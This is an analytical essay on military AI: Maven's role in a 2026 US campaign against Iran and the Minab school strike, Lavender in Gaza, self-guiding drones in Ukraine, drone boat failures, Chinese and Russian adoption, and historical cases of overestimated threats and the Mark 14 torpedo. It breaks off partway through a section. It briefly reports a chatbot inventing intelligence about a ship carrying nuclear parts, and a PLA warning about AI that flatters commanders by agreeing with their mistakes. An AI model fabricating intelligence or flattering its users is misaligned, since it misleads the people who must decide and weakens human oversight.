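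Maven was still of some use in 2024, despite its lower score. Accuracy counts missed targets and false alarms alike, but they do different harm. The army is no worse off if the software misses a tank in footage that nobody would have had time to watch. But if the software labels a tractor as a tank, someone may bomb the tractor unless a person notices the mistake.

Maven's clearest advantage is that it saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that only gathered the data would save most of their working day, regardless of how well it recognised tanks.

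The United States used Maven on a far larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons for them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks they were striking 300 to 500 a day, and they reached 13,000 in 38 days.

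How much Maven contributed to this pace is uncertain. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. The two comparisons use different baselines, and neither separates the effect of the software from the effects of more aircraft, better missiles or a longer list of targets prepared in advance.

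Much less is public about how well the software worked. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to comment on its performance in the war. The Pentagon did release usage figures. From one month to the next, use on classified networks rose by 89%, and peak daily use of its language models, measured in the fragments of text they process, grew about 45-fold, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The department gave no specific examples when asked what this use had produced in the war. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

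The department responds to such worries by saying that people check the machine. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, in a statement that CSET quotes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people and machines both make mistakes alone and that he wants each to catch the other's. This could work well if people have enough time to check. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, so the value of the human check depends on how many people share the work.

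### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. News reports based on the Pentagon's inquiry put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

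The evidence points first to outdated records. The school's building was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and later had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled it a military target when the information reached Central Command. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

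Maven's part is less clear. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review spoke to Bloomberg in September, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. They said staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The officials named three failures: overreliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

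Nobody has shown publicly that an AI error caused the strike. On the available evidence, people gave Maven a record that already described the building as military, rather than Maven misclassifying an image of a school as a barracks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources in March who said much the same. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critics of the Pentagon's haste, also attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. In September, the officials made the narrower charge that people had checked less carefully because they trusted the software. This is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources. Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the full report would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which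 relayed another Bloomberg story.

The older way of choosing targets might also have hit the school. In 1999, American planners working without AI relied on outdated maps and databases and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. But the officials said that striking so many targets in a day in the Iran campaign had cut the time for extra confirmation, which left less chance to notice the error. Central Command had also reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of any such team in the department reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. United Nations investigators found in September that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime.

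Software might have caught the mistake if it had been designed to look for it. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some. A program can compare thousands of old records with recent images, which a few analysts cannot do in a day.

AI was more directly at fault in another case reported the same month, because it made up the intelligence itself. Torpey writes that a chatbot used by a special operations analyst falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship.

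### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, an AI system called Lavender used patterns in surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said the army approved its general use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct.

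If the 10% error rate held for Lavender's whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The officers said that those wrongly listed included police, civil defence workers, and people who shared a name with a militant. The rate covers only names on the list, so it doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed or how many of the people it wrongly marked later died in a strike. It comes from the accounts of a few officers, and the army has not published the sample.

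Officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer working 40 hours a week could check all 37,000 names in just over five weeks. Twenty seconds is enough to notice a woman's name or voice, but it seems too short to establish whether a man is a fighter or only related to one.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that the software is a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two descriptions may partly overlap, since a database that ranks people could officially be a tool for analysts but in practice be the main source of targets. Outsiders cannot determine this without records of how long analysts spent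 on each name and how often they rejected one.

There is no public error rate for lists that Israeli analysts made without Lavender. One officer who had used it trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, reasonably, since anger and fatigue do not affect software. But according to officers, in earlier wars the army targeted only senior commanders this way and checked each one at length. Lavender let the army target thousands of junior members, so even with the same error rate as human analysts, it would have wrongly listed many more people.

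### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI usually plays a smaller role. A soldier flies a small explosive drone using the view from its camera. As the drone drops towards a vehicle, trees and hills can block its radio link, and a jammer on the vehicle can drown it out, so many drones miss in the last few hundred metres. With *terminal guidance*, the soldier marks the target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact, even if the link fails. The drone is semi-autonomous because a person has picked the target.

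In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent if each unguided drone has a 15% chance of hitting and the chances are independent, since eight drones then have a 73% chance of at least one hit, about the same as one guided drone. Under a strong jammer the chances are not independent, and all eight may fail.

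Other estimates for drones under manual control are higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that between 20% and 40% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones reached their targets, depending on the place and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew such drones in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2025 that 43% of his unit's flights hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions that the team called off before launch because of weather, faults or interference.

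AI guidance makes a drone at least three and a half times as likely to succeed compared with Bondar's baseline, but less than twice as likely compared with Jajcay's 43%. None of these figures comes from a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. Crews may save the more expensive guided drones for clear days or for targets they can see well. The figures also date from 2025 or earlier, and both sides change their jammers and drones every few months. The gain is probably real, because the software deals with a known cause of failure, but its size in late 2026 is uncertain.

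Both armies also counter jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the video and commands, and radio jammers cannot affect it. The pilot keeps control until impact and can turn away if the target proves to be an ambulance. However, the fibre adds weight and can snag or break. A fair test of AI guidance would compare it with these drones as well as with radio-controlled ones.

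Official claims of success also need checking. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers on Russian airfields with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Kreps cites the operation as an example of AI-assisted drones moving rapidly into use. Ukraine said that it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that it had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly ten of them. Even the lower figure was a remarkable result for such cheap weapons, but nobody has published how much the AI contributed to it.

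A hit rate also does not show whether the drone hit the right target. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, and the software can cause a mistake only by losing it or drifting to something nearby. Mistakes are harder to assess when the drone chooses. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can identify such a drone's computer and camera from wreckage, but not how often it selects civilians instead of soldiers. Partial autonomy is dangerous too. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the Minab strike a familiar risk of semi-autonomous warfare.

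### American trials of drone boats and aircraft

In tests, US drone boats have had trouble with tasks simpler than choosing a target. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat that was towing it. The support boat's captain went into the sea but was not seriously hurt. Reuters revealed both accidents that August and attributed them to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

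The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats had stopped responding to commands and sat idle in the water during a Navy exercise that May. The boats ran control software from Anduril, an American weapons company. They idled as a safety measure, which is better than speeding off, but a stationary boat in the dark endangers other vessels, and sailors warned in a report that someone could have died. Many boats stopped at once, which means they shared a fault.

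The newspaper also found problems with Anduril's aircraft. A mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, its uncrewed fighter jet, in a ground test, but that is not evidence about the AI. The failures of Anduril's Altius attack drone matter more because they happened in combat. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using the drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed or missed their targets. Anduril responded that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

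That defence is fair for the trials, since a collision off California lets engineers repair a fault before a war. It is weaker for Altius, which soldiers had already taken to the front. Crewed ships have had worse accidents. In 2017 two American destroyers, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors in total. But the Navy's crewed ships spend far more hours at sea than its drone boats do, so a useful comparison needs collisions per hour at sea, not just the number of collisions.

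## Are rivals really adopting military AI faster?

The United States used Maven to help plan thousands of strikes on Iran, and Russia and Ukraine have both sent drones to the front that steer themselves onto a target. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders judge their progress from documents, parades and exercises. A claim that a rival is adopting AI "faster" can mean that it does better research, buys more AI, equips more units with it, or uses it more effectively in operations.

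A country can do well at one stage of adoption and badly at the next. A Chinese university might publish a new method for finding submarines in 2023, and the navy might order a prototype in 2024 and install the system on ten ships in 2026. If the crews then switch it off because it keeps misidentifying whales as submarines, the navy has gained nothing it could use in a war.

A rival can also adopt AI faster and still be behind. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units with useful AI and adds 100 a year, while a rival has 200 and adds 300 a year. The rival adopts AI three times as fast but needs four years to catch up. So Hegseth could be right both that America has a lead and that delay is dangerous. To judge how dangerous delay is, he would need to know the size of the lead and both adoption rates, which no public source gives.

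### China's research and purchases

American companies still make the most capable AI models, but their lead over China is small enough to worry the Pentagon. Its officials wrote that Chinese progress on large language models during 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap", according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). Some of the catching up relies on American work. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers were training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Training on a rival's outputs can close a gap quickly, but it's harder to overtake the rival that way.

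The main constraint on Chinese developers in 2024 was a shortage of advanced AI chips, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress. They tried to get round it by stockpiling chips, buying them through shell companies and writing more efficient software. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and its parent firm had stored about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips.

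The best public evidence about purchases comes from PLA notices inviting companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to find ships and submarines, combine reports from many sensors, suggest targets and predict political unrest. In one notice, it sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months, about as long as Hegseth gave his pace-setting projects to show a first result. The PLA seems to be trying many things and expecting some to fail. Many notices also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which keeps out some newcomers.

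CSET separately counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and nearly four in five of them won only one. Of the 15 most frequent winners, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence sector.

The 2,857 awards equal about a third of the 9,000 requests, but nobody has matched individual requests to awards, so the share of requests that led to a contract is unknown. The roughly 1,430 awards a year in 2023 and 2024 are about four times the 343 AI-related equipment contracts that an earlier CSET study found in records from 2020. However, the earlier study counted only equipment, drew on a different set of records, and included purchases by state-owned arms companies. Purchases may well have grown fast, but these studies can't show by how much. They also can't show that China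 buys AI faster than the United States, because that would take a count of American contracts by the same method.

Total spending is an even weaker guide. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's estimate that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment, but the estimate covers all equipment, including ordinary ships and shells.

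### What Chinese units have and can do

Beijing's military parade of September 2025 prominently featured unmanned vehicles. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets. A parade can show that a vehicle exists and moves, but not how many the army has or how much of the steering and targeting the vehicle can do by itself.

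The Pentagon judged that the AI features advertised at an earlier display, the Zhuhai air show of November 2024, were either "aspirational" claims about the future or modest abilities for narrow jobs. It said that the unmanned systems China was still developing generally needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. This judgement is striking because the Pentagon uses the same report to warn Congress about China's military growth. But it describes 2024, and AI can change a lot in two years.

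Exercises since then show more drones, but they are not evidence of more AI. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that a Chinese WZ-7 surveillance drone flew over Pratas, an island Taiwan controls, for four minutes on 17 January 2026. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, also described an operation in which Chinese drones broadcast false identities. Analysts saw the flights as rehearsals for a conflict, but a ground crew can fly such a drone and change its signal without machine learning.

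There is better evidence that the PLA is using commercial language models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news agency story about a report by two US House committees, describes the use of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises. The committees cited procurement records in which the military sought servers to run such models for a command system. These records are fairly solid evidence of intent, although the committees' Republican chairmen want wider restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have a reason to stress its military uses.

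Specialists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. According to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the three CSET researchers argued in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that China had got further with military AI than most observers assume. But in their procurement study, published a month earlier, Probasco and colleagues said they could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting the technology and had no information on how well it worked in tests or operations. The evidence is therefore stronger on the breadth of China's effort than on its results.

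Effective use of military AI also depends on the people using it. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries who had dealt with the PLA. They concluded that the PLA could struggle to find and strike targets it had not planned for, a task that targeting AI should speed up. They also cite corruption, including falsified training certificates. The operators had mostly seen Chinese forces in peacetime, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that every military, including America's, would face serious difficulties in a war between major powers.

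### The doubts of Chinese military writers

Chinese specialists themselves describe many obstacles. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. Officers and researchers linked to the PLA wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. One group from Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration.

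Data was a major worry. Writers from a naval academy said that some military records existed only on paper, so they couldn't be used to train a model. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for four decades and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat. A model trained on those exercises may learn habits that fail against a real enemy. China's sensors were also a concern, because even good software can do little with data from poor sonar.

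The Chinese experts' doubts about trust would be familiar to Amodei. They wrote that nobody could explain why a neural network reached its answer, that an enemy could fool it with altered inputs, and that it might attack friendly troops. Some feared that operators would rely on it too much. They also worried that China's military standards, testing and evaluation were too weak. Weak testing could help China equip its units sooner. China would then look faster by a count of equipped units, but it could still do worse in battle.

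These articles have limits as evidence. Their writers may not have known about secret programmes, and a researcher who wants money for better sensors has a reason to call the present ones poor. Censorship probably has the opposite effect, because it hides the most embarrassing failures. The articles also predate the recent boom in language models, but newer writing still contains doubts. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. It found that many Chinese decision-makers were starting to recognise that connecting AI across the force would be hard and could create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

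China's centralised command adds a problem that better engineering cannot easily solve. By August 2026, Xi Jinping's purges had removed five of the six officers he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Lim argues that frightened officers will report what their superiors want to hear, and that AI will learn from those reports. For example, a missile unit with 20 working launchers might report 28. Planning software would then assign targets to all 28, and eight targets would escape attack. FPRI (2025), a Philadelphia think tank, similarly argued that censored intelligence could make Chinese planning software overconfident about a war over Taiwan.

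Lim's argument applies only to software that relies on human reports, and not, for example, to a program that finds ships in satellite pictures. Lim also has not shown that false reports have already damaged a Chinese AI system. But the Central Military Commission issued rules at the end of 2025 against "fabricated training results", so its leaders evidently think false reporting is common enough to forbid. They may also want AI partly because they distrust their officers' judgement, as Probasco and colleagues suggest. If so, they are trying to fix weak command with software that depends on honest reports from the same officers.

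### Russia under wartime pressure

Russia has had a stronger reason than China to adopt military AI quickly, because Ukrainian jammers have brought down its drones throughout the war. Its crews can also test new guidance software in combat and learn the same day whether the drone hit its target. In 2024 Russia set up Rubicon, a centre that trains skilled drone crews and tests new equipment, and in November 2025 it announced that it had formed a separate branch for unmanned forces. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones the year before. He did not say how many used AI, and soldiers steered most small attack drones by hand.

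Russia appears to have had at least one autonomous AI weapon at the front by mid-2025, the V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can select its own targets. The drone's parts also show that Russia depends on foreign technology. According to the same Ukrainian service, it carried a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a module from Nvidia, an American company. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, works mostly with 90-nanometre and coarser technology, which the world's leading manufacturers introduced about 20 years ago. Chinese state-owned companies have supplied semiconductors, radars and sensors for Russian arms production, according to the Department of War.

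The chip shortage probably limits self-guiding drones much less than large general-purpose models. A drone needs only one small module, and a smuggler can fit hundreds of these modules in a suitcase. Training a large model takes thousands of the most advanced chips running together. It also takes engineers, and Russia has been losing them to emigration since 2022. So Russia can plausibly build many such drones while depending on foreign models for planning and intelligence software.

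Russia has also displayed machines that did not work reliably. In May 2018 it paraded the Uran-9, a remotely operated robot tank, through Red Square. The next month a Russian military researcher told a conference that operators in Syria had at times lost contact with the vehicle, once for about an hour and a half, and could control it only within a few hundred metres. The Uran-9 was not an AI weapon, but foreign analysts who judged it from the parade would have badly overrated it.

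### Two American claims

Hegseth's claim that America already leads is best supported in research, where American companies have the strongest models and better access to chips. It also seems right for targeting software. The United States used Maven throughout a campaign of 13,000 strikes, and China has had no comparable chance to try its own systems in war. The American military also uses AI widely for desk work, through GenAI.mil, but that is little evidence about its adoption of AI weapons.

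It is doubtful that the United States leads in small attack drones. Russia has had years of daily practice in a war with heavy jamming, while the Pentagon fell well short of its plan to field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025. American forces may have better individual machines, but Russian crews have almost certainly used more self-guiding drones in combat. Even where the United States does lead in using AI, it may not be using it well, and there is no error rate for Maven in Iran to check this against.

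Trump's NSPM-11 makes a different claim, that competitors deploy AI with little regard for human oversight. China's official position is almost the opposite. An article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, said on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", as quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim searched the newspaper's archive and found that articles insisting on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles mentioning AI grew at a slightly slower rate over the same period, from 967 to 2,513.

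Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that the newspaper also warned in June 2026 about AI that flatters its users by agreeing with their mistakes, calling it a "severe threat". This is a practical worry for human oversight, because a commander cannot correct an assistant that has just agreed with them.

Newspaper articles are official statements, and an army can print them while doing something else. Lim makes the same point and treats the counts as a record of the army's public commitment. China has also told the United Nations that it considers autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they have several extreme features at once, such as being impossible to switch off. Hardly any real weapon would meet that description. Still, NSPM-11's claim conflicts with China's stated policy, with the worries of its experts and with the Pentagon's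 own finding that Chinese unmanned systems mostly still needed people. The claim has more support for Russia because of the V2U. American policy permits autonomous weapons, so the difference in rules between the three countries is smaller than Trump implies.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Each side seems to think the other is ahead or soon will be. Bresnick notes that American officials feared China would overtake them, while most of the Chinese experts he read thought America was ahead. Liu (2026) reported that in April 2026 PLA Daily urged the Chinese military to integrate AI faster, pointing to the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Americans who want faster adoption can now cite the PLA Daily article to support their own case.

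One likely reason for this is that armies see their own failures but mostly their rivals' displays. The US Navy knows that its drone boats stalled in an exercise. If Chinese boats did the same, the PLA would not announce it. Officials also face worse consequences for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, and armed forces that want new weapons benefit when a rival looks threatening.

American intelligence made two large overestimates of this kind in the 1950s. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, by the usual account, ten new Bison heavy bombers flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. Analysts took this as a sign of mass production. By 1956 they were forecasting that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget. American U-2 spy planes then photographed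 Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than expected. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200.

American fears of a missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet industry could field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about mass production, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

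The missile forecast went wrong because analysts estimated what Soviet factories could build, and politicians treated that estimate as a prediction of what the factories would build. Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. Counting 9,000 Chinese requests for AI as 9,000 working systems would be a similar mistake.

Secret programmes can also be further along than they look. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953. In the 1960s, after the missile gap had proved false, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were repeatedly too low.

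Military AI is easier to hide than bombers or missiles. A satellite can photograph a launch pad, but a drone that needs a pilot can look identical to one that picks its own targets. An army could turn the first into the second overnight with a software update. The CSET researchers saw only unclassified notices, found no requests for major weapons among them, and report that the notices are no longer online. The most dangerous Chinese programmes, if they exist, are therefore the least likely to appear in public evidence. American agencies may know more from spying, but Hegseth's memo cites no such intelligence.

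This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for rival AI weapons, for example with jammers, decoys and better air defence. It is a weaker reason to field an unproven weapon, because a rival's hidden success would not make that weapon more reliable.

| Country | Known | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The PLA published more than 9,000 AI-related requests in 2023–24 and awarded at least 2,857 contracts. It has paraded many unmanned vehicles and sought servers to run commercial language models. | It is experimenting widely and quickly. Poor data, weak testing and fear of reporting bad news probably slow effective use. | How many units have working AI weapons, how those weapons perform under jamming, and what secret programmes exist |
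| Russia | It has used drones on a vast scale in Ukraine and relies on foreign chips and Chinese parts. | It had at least one autonomous AI weapon in combat by mid-2025, and it learns quickly from the front. Chips limit its large models more than its small drones. | What share of its drones use AI, and how often they hit the wrong target |
| United States | Its companies lead in AI models. It used Maven in a campaign of 13,000 strikes and has given chatbots to staff across the Pentagon. | It leads China in using AI for targeting in war, but probably trails Russia in combat use of small self-guiding drones. | How accurate its targeting AI is, how large its lead over China is, and whether that lead is shrinking |

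## What happened to armed forces that adopted new weapons too early or too late?

The US Navy made both mistakes with torpedoes in the Second World War. For almost two years its submarines fought Japan with a torpedo that the Navy had hardly tested, and many of the torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or did not explode at all. Meanwhile, its cruisers and destroyers sailed unknowingly into range of a Japanese torpedo that the Navy's experts had refused to believe in.

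### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines. Its most advanced part was the Mark 6 exploder, a secret device that detected how a ship's steel hull changes the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead as the torpedo passed underneath. An explosion under the keel can break a ship in two. A hit on the side does less damage, because by the 1920s navies were giving battleships a second, outer hull to absorb the blast.

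The Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, started work on the exploder in 1922. In May 1926 it fired two live torpedoes at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it, according to *A New Perspective* in The Submarine Review. At 95% confidence, one success in two trials fits any success rate from about 1% to 99%. The Navy adopted the exploder anyway and, according to its own history, *Torpedoes*, did not repeat the live test before the war. The 1926 test also used an older torpedo model, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy had never tested a live Mark 14 against a ship when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

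Money was a large part of the reason. A torpedo cost about $10,000 during the Depression, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to a history from the Naval Submarine League. But 29 live shots, enough to show 90% reliability if all of them succeeded, would have used up $290,000 worth of torpedoes. By June 1942, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 in combat, worth about $8 million, with very little success.

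In peacetime, crews practised with dummy heads that made the torpedo float after its run so they could reuse it. They set it to pass safely under the target ship, and nobody measured how far under. In 1938 a group of destroyers off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their noses from the seabed, 90 feet down. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

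*Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that in the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank only three ships. The torpedo had three serious faults, each of which hid the next, though some shots were surely badly aimed as well.

First, the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. A gauge near the tail controlled the depth by measuring water pressure, but water rushing past the tail lowered the pressure there, so the gauge read too shallow and steered the torpedo down. Newport's testers missed the error because their recording instrument also measured pressure, at a spot where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount. Both instruments were accurate in still water. The real warheads were heavier than the practice heads, which made the torpedo run even deeper.

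Once crews had corrected for the depth, the torpedoes passed closer to enemy hulls, and more of them exploded too soon, sometimes 50 feet short. A ship disturbs the Earth's magnetic field differently near the equator, where the field is almost horizontal, than at Newport, where it slopes steeply. When the Navy switched off the magnetic part, the torpedoes had to explode on contact, and many did not. The contact mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots. At the Mark 14's 46 knots, a square hit had nearly twice the force and could bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so it was more likely to fail than a glancing hit.

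Captains complained from the first month of the war, and in late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. An officer whom Matthews quotes recalled that the team's expert turned a steering gyroscope the wrong way round, apparently to see whether the officer would notice. The officer did, and the expert found no fault in the crew's work, but the team's report still blamed the crews. The Navy removed several captains from command for poor results, although Cox (2017) points out in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that some of them may have deserved it.

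Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Australia, ran his own test on 20 June 1942. His crews fired torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that the torpedoes were running about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau criticised his method and accepted the fault only on 1 August, after the head of the Navy had intervened. The argument over the magnetic exploder lasted longer. Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, ordered his crews to disconnect the exploder. An admiral who had helped to develop it kept it in use in the south-west Pacific for months afterwards.

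Unreliable records prolonged the dispute. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. Some captains secretly disconnected the exploder and then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used extra torpedoes. In mid-1943 a fleet report listed only nine failures of the contact mechanism in more than 1,800 shots, a figure that *Torpedoes* concedes was untrue.

The submarine Tinosa produced clearer evidence that July. It crippled one of Japan's largest tankers, then fired torpedo after torpedo into the motionless ship, but none exploded. Its captain brought his last torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped ten dummy warheads onto a steel plate from 90 feet. Seven failed to go off, according to a second account from the Naval Submarine League. A lighter firing mechanism fixed the fault, and on 30 September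 1943 the submarine Barb sailed with 20 modified torpedoes. The Mark 14 became dependable and stayed in service until 1980.

The Navy did not rush the Mark 14, although its faults are often blamed on haste. The Navy had 15 years between the 1926 test and Pearl Harbor, but it learned almost nothing in that time because it ran no realistic tests. It also kept the exploder so secret that until 1941 crews carried a version without the magnetic part. *Torpedoes* argues that giving them the real device earlier would have exposed its faults, since every practice shot under a ship would have been a test. Waiting makes a weapon safer only if someone uses the time to test it, and crews can do some of that testing in training.

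### New weapons in place of old ones

A weapon can also do roughly what its designers intended and still weaken the army that buys it. Kendrick Kuo's *Dangerous Changes* (2022) argues that this is most likely when a force has more commitments than its resources can cover. Cutting commitments and raising the budget are both politically painful, so a new weapon that seems able to do more with less becomes very attractive. Leaders cut older forces to pay for it before they have good evidence that it works. When war comes, the new weapon cannot do the whole job, and the forces that might have covered its weaknesses are gone or out of practice.

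Kuo's case is the British army between the world wars, which had an empire to guard and little money. It set up an Experimental Mechanized Force in 1927 and developed a bold doctrine of fast tank warfare. Tuck (2023), summarising the case, writes that this doctrine relied too much on tanks and too little on combined arms, in which tanks, infantry and artillery protect one another.

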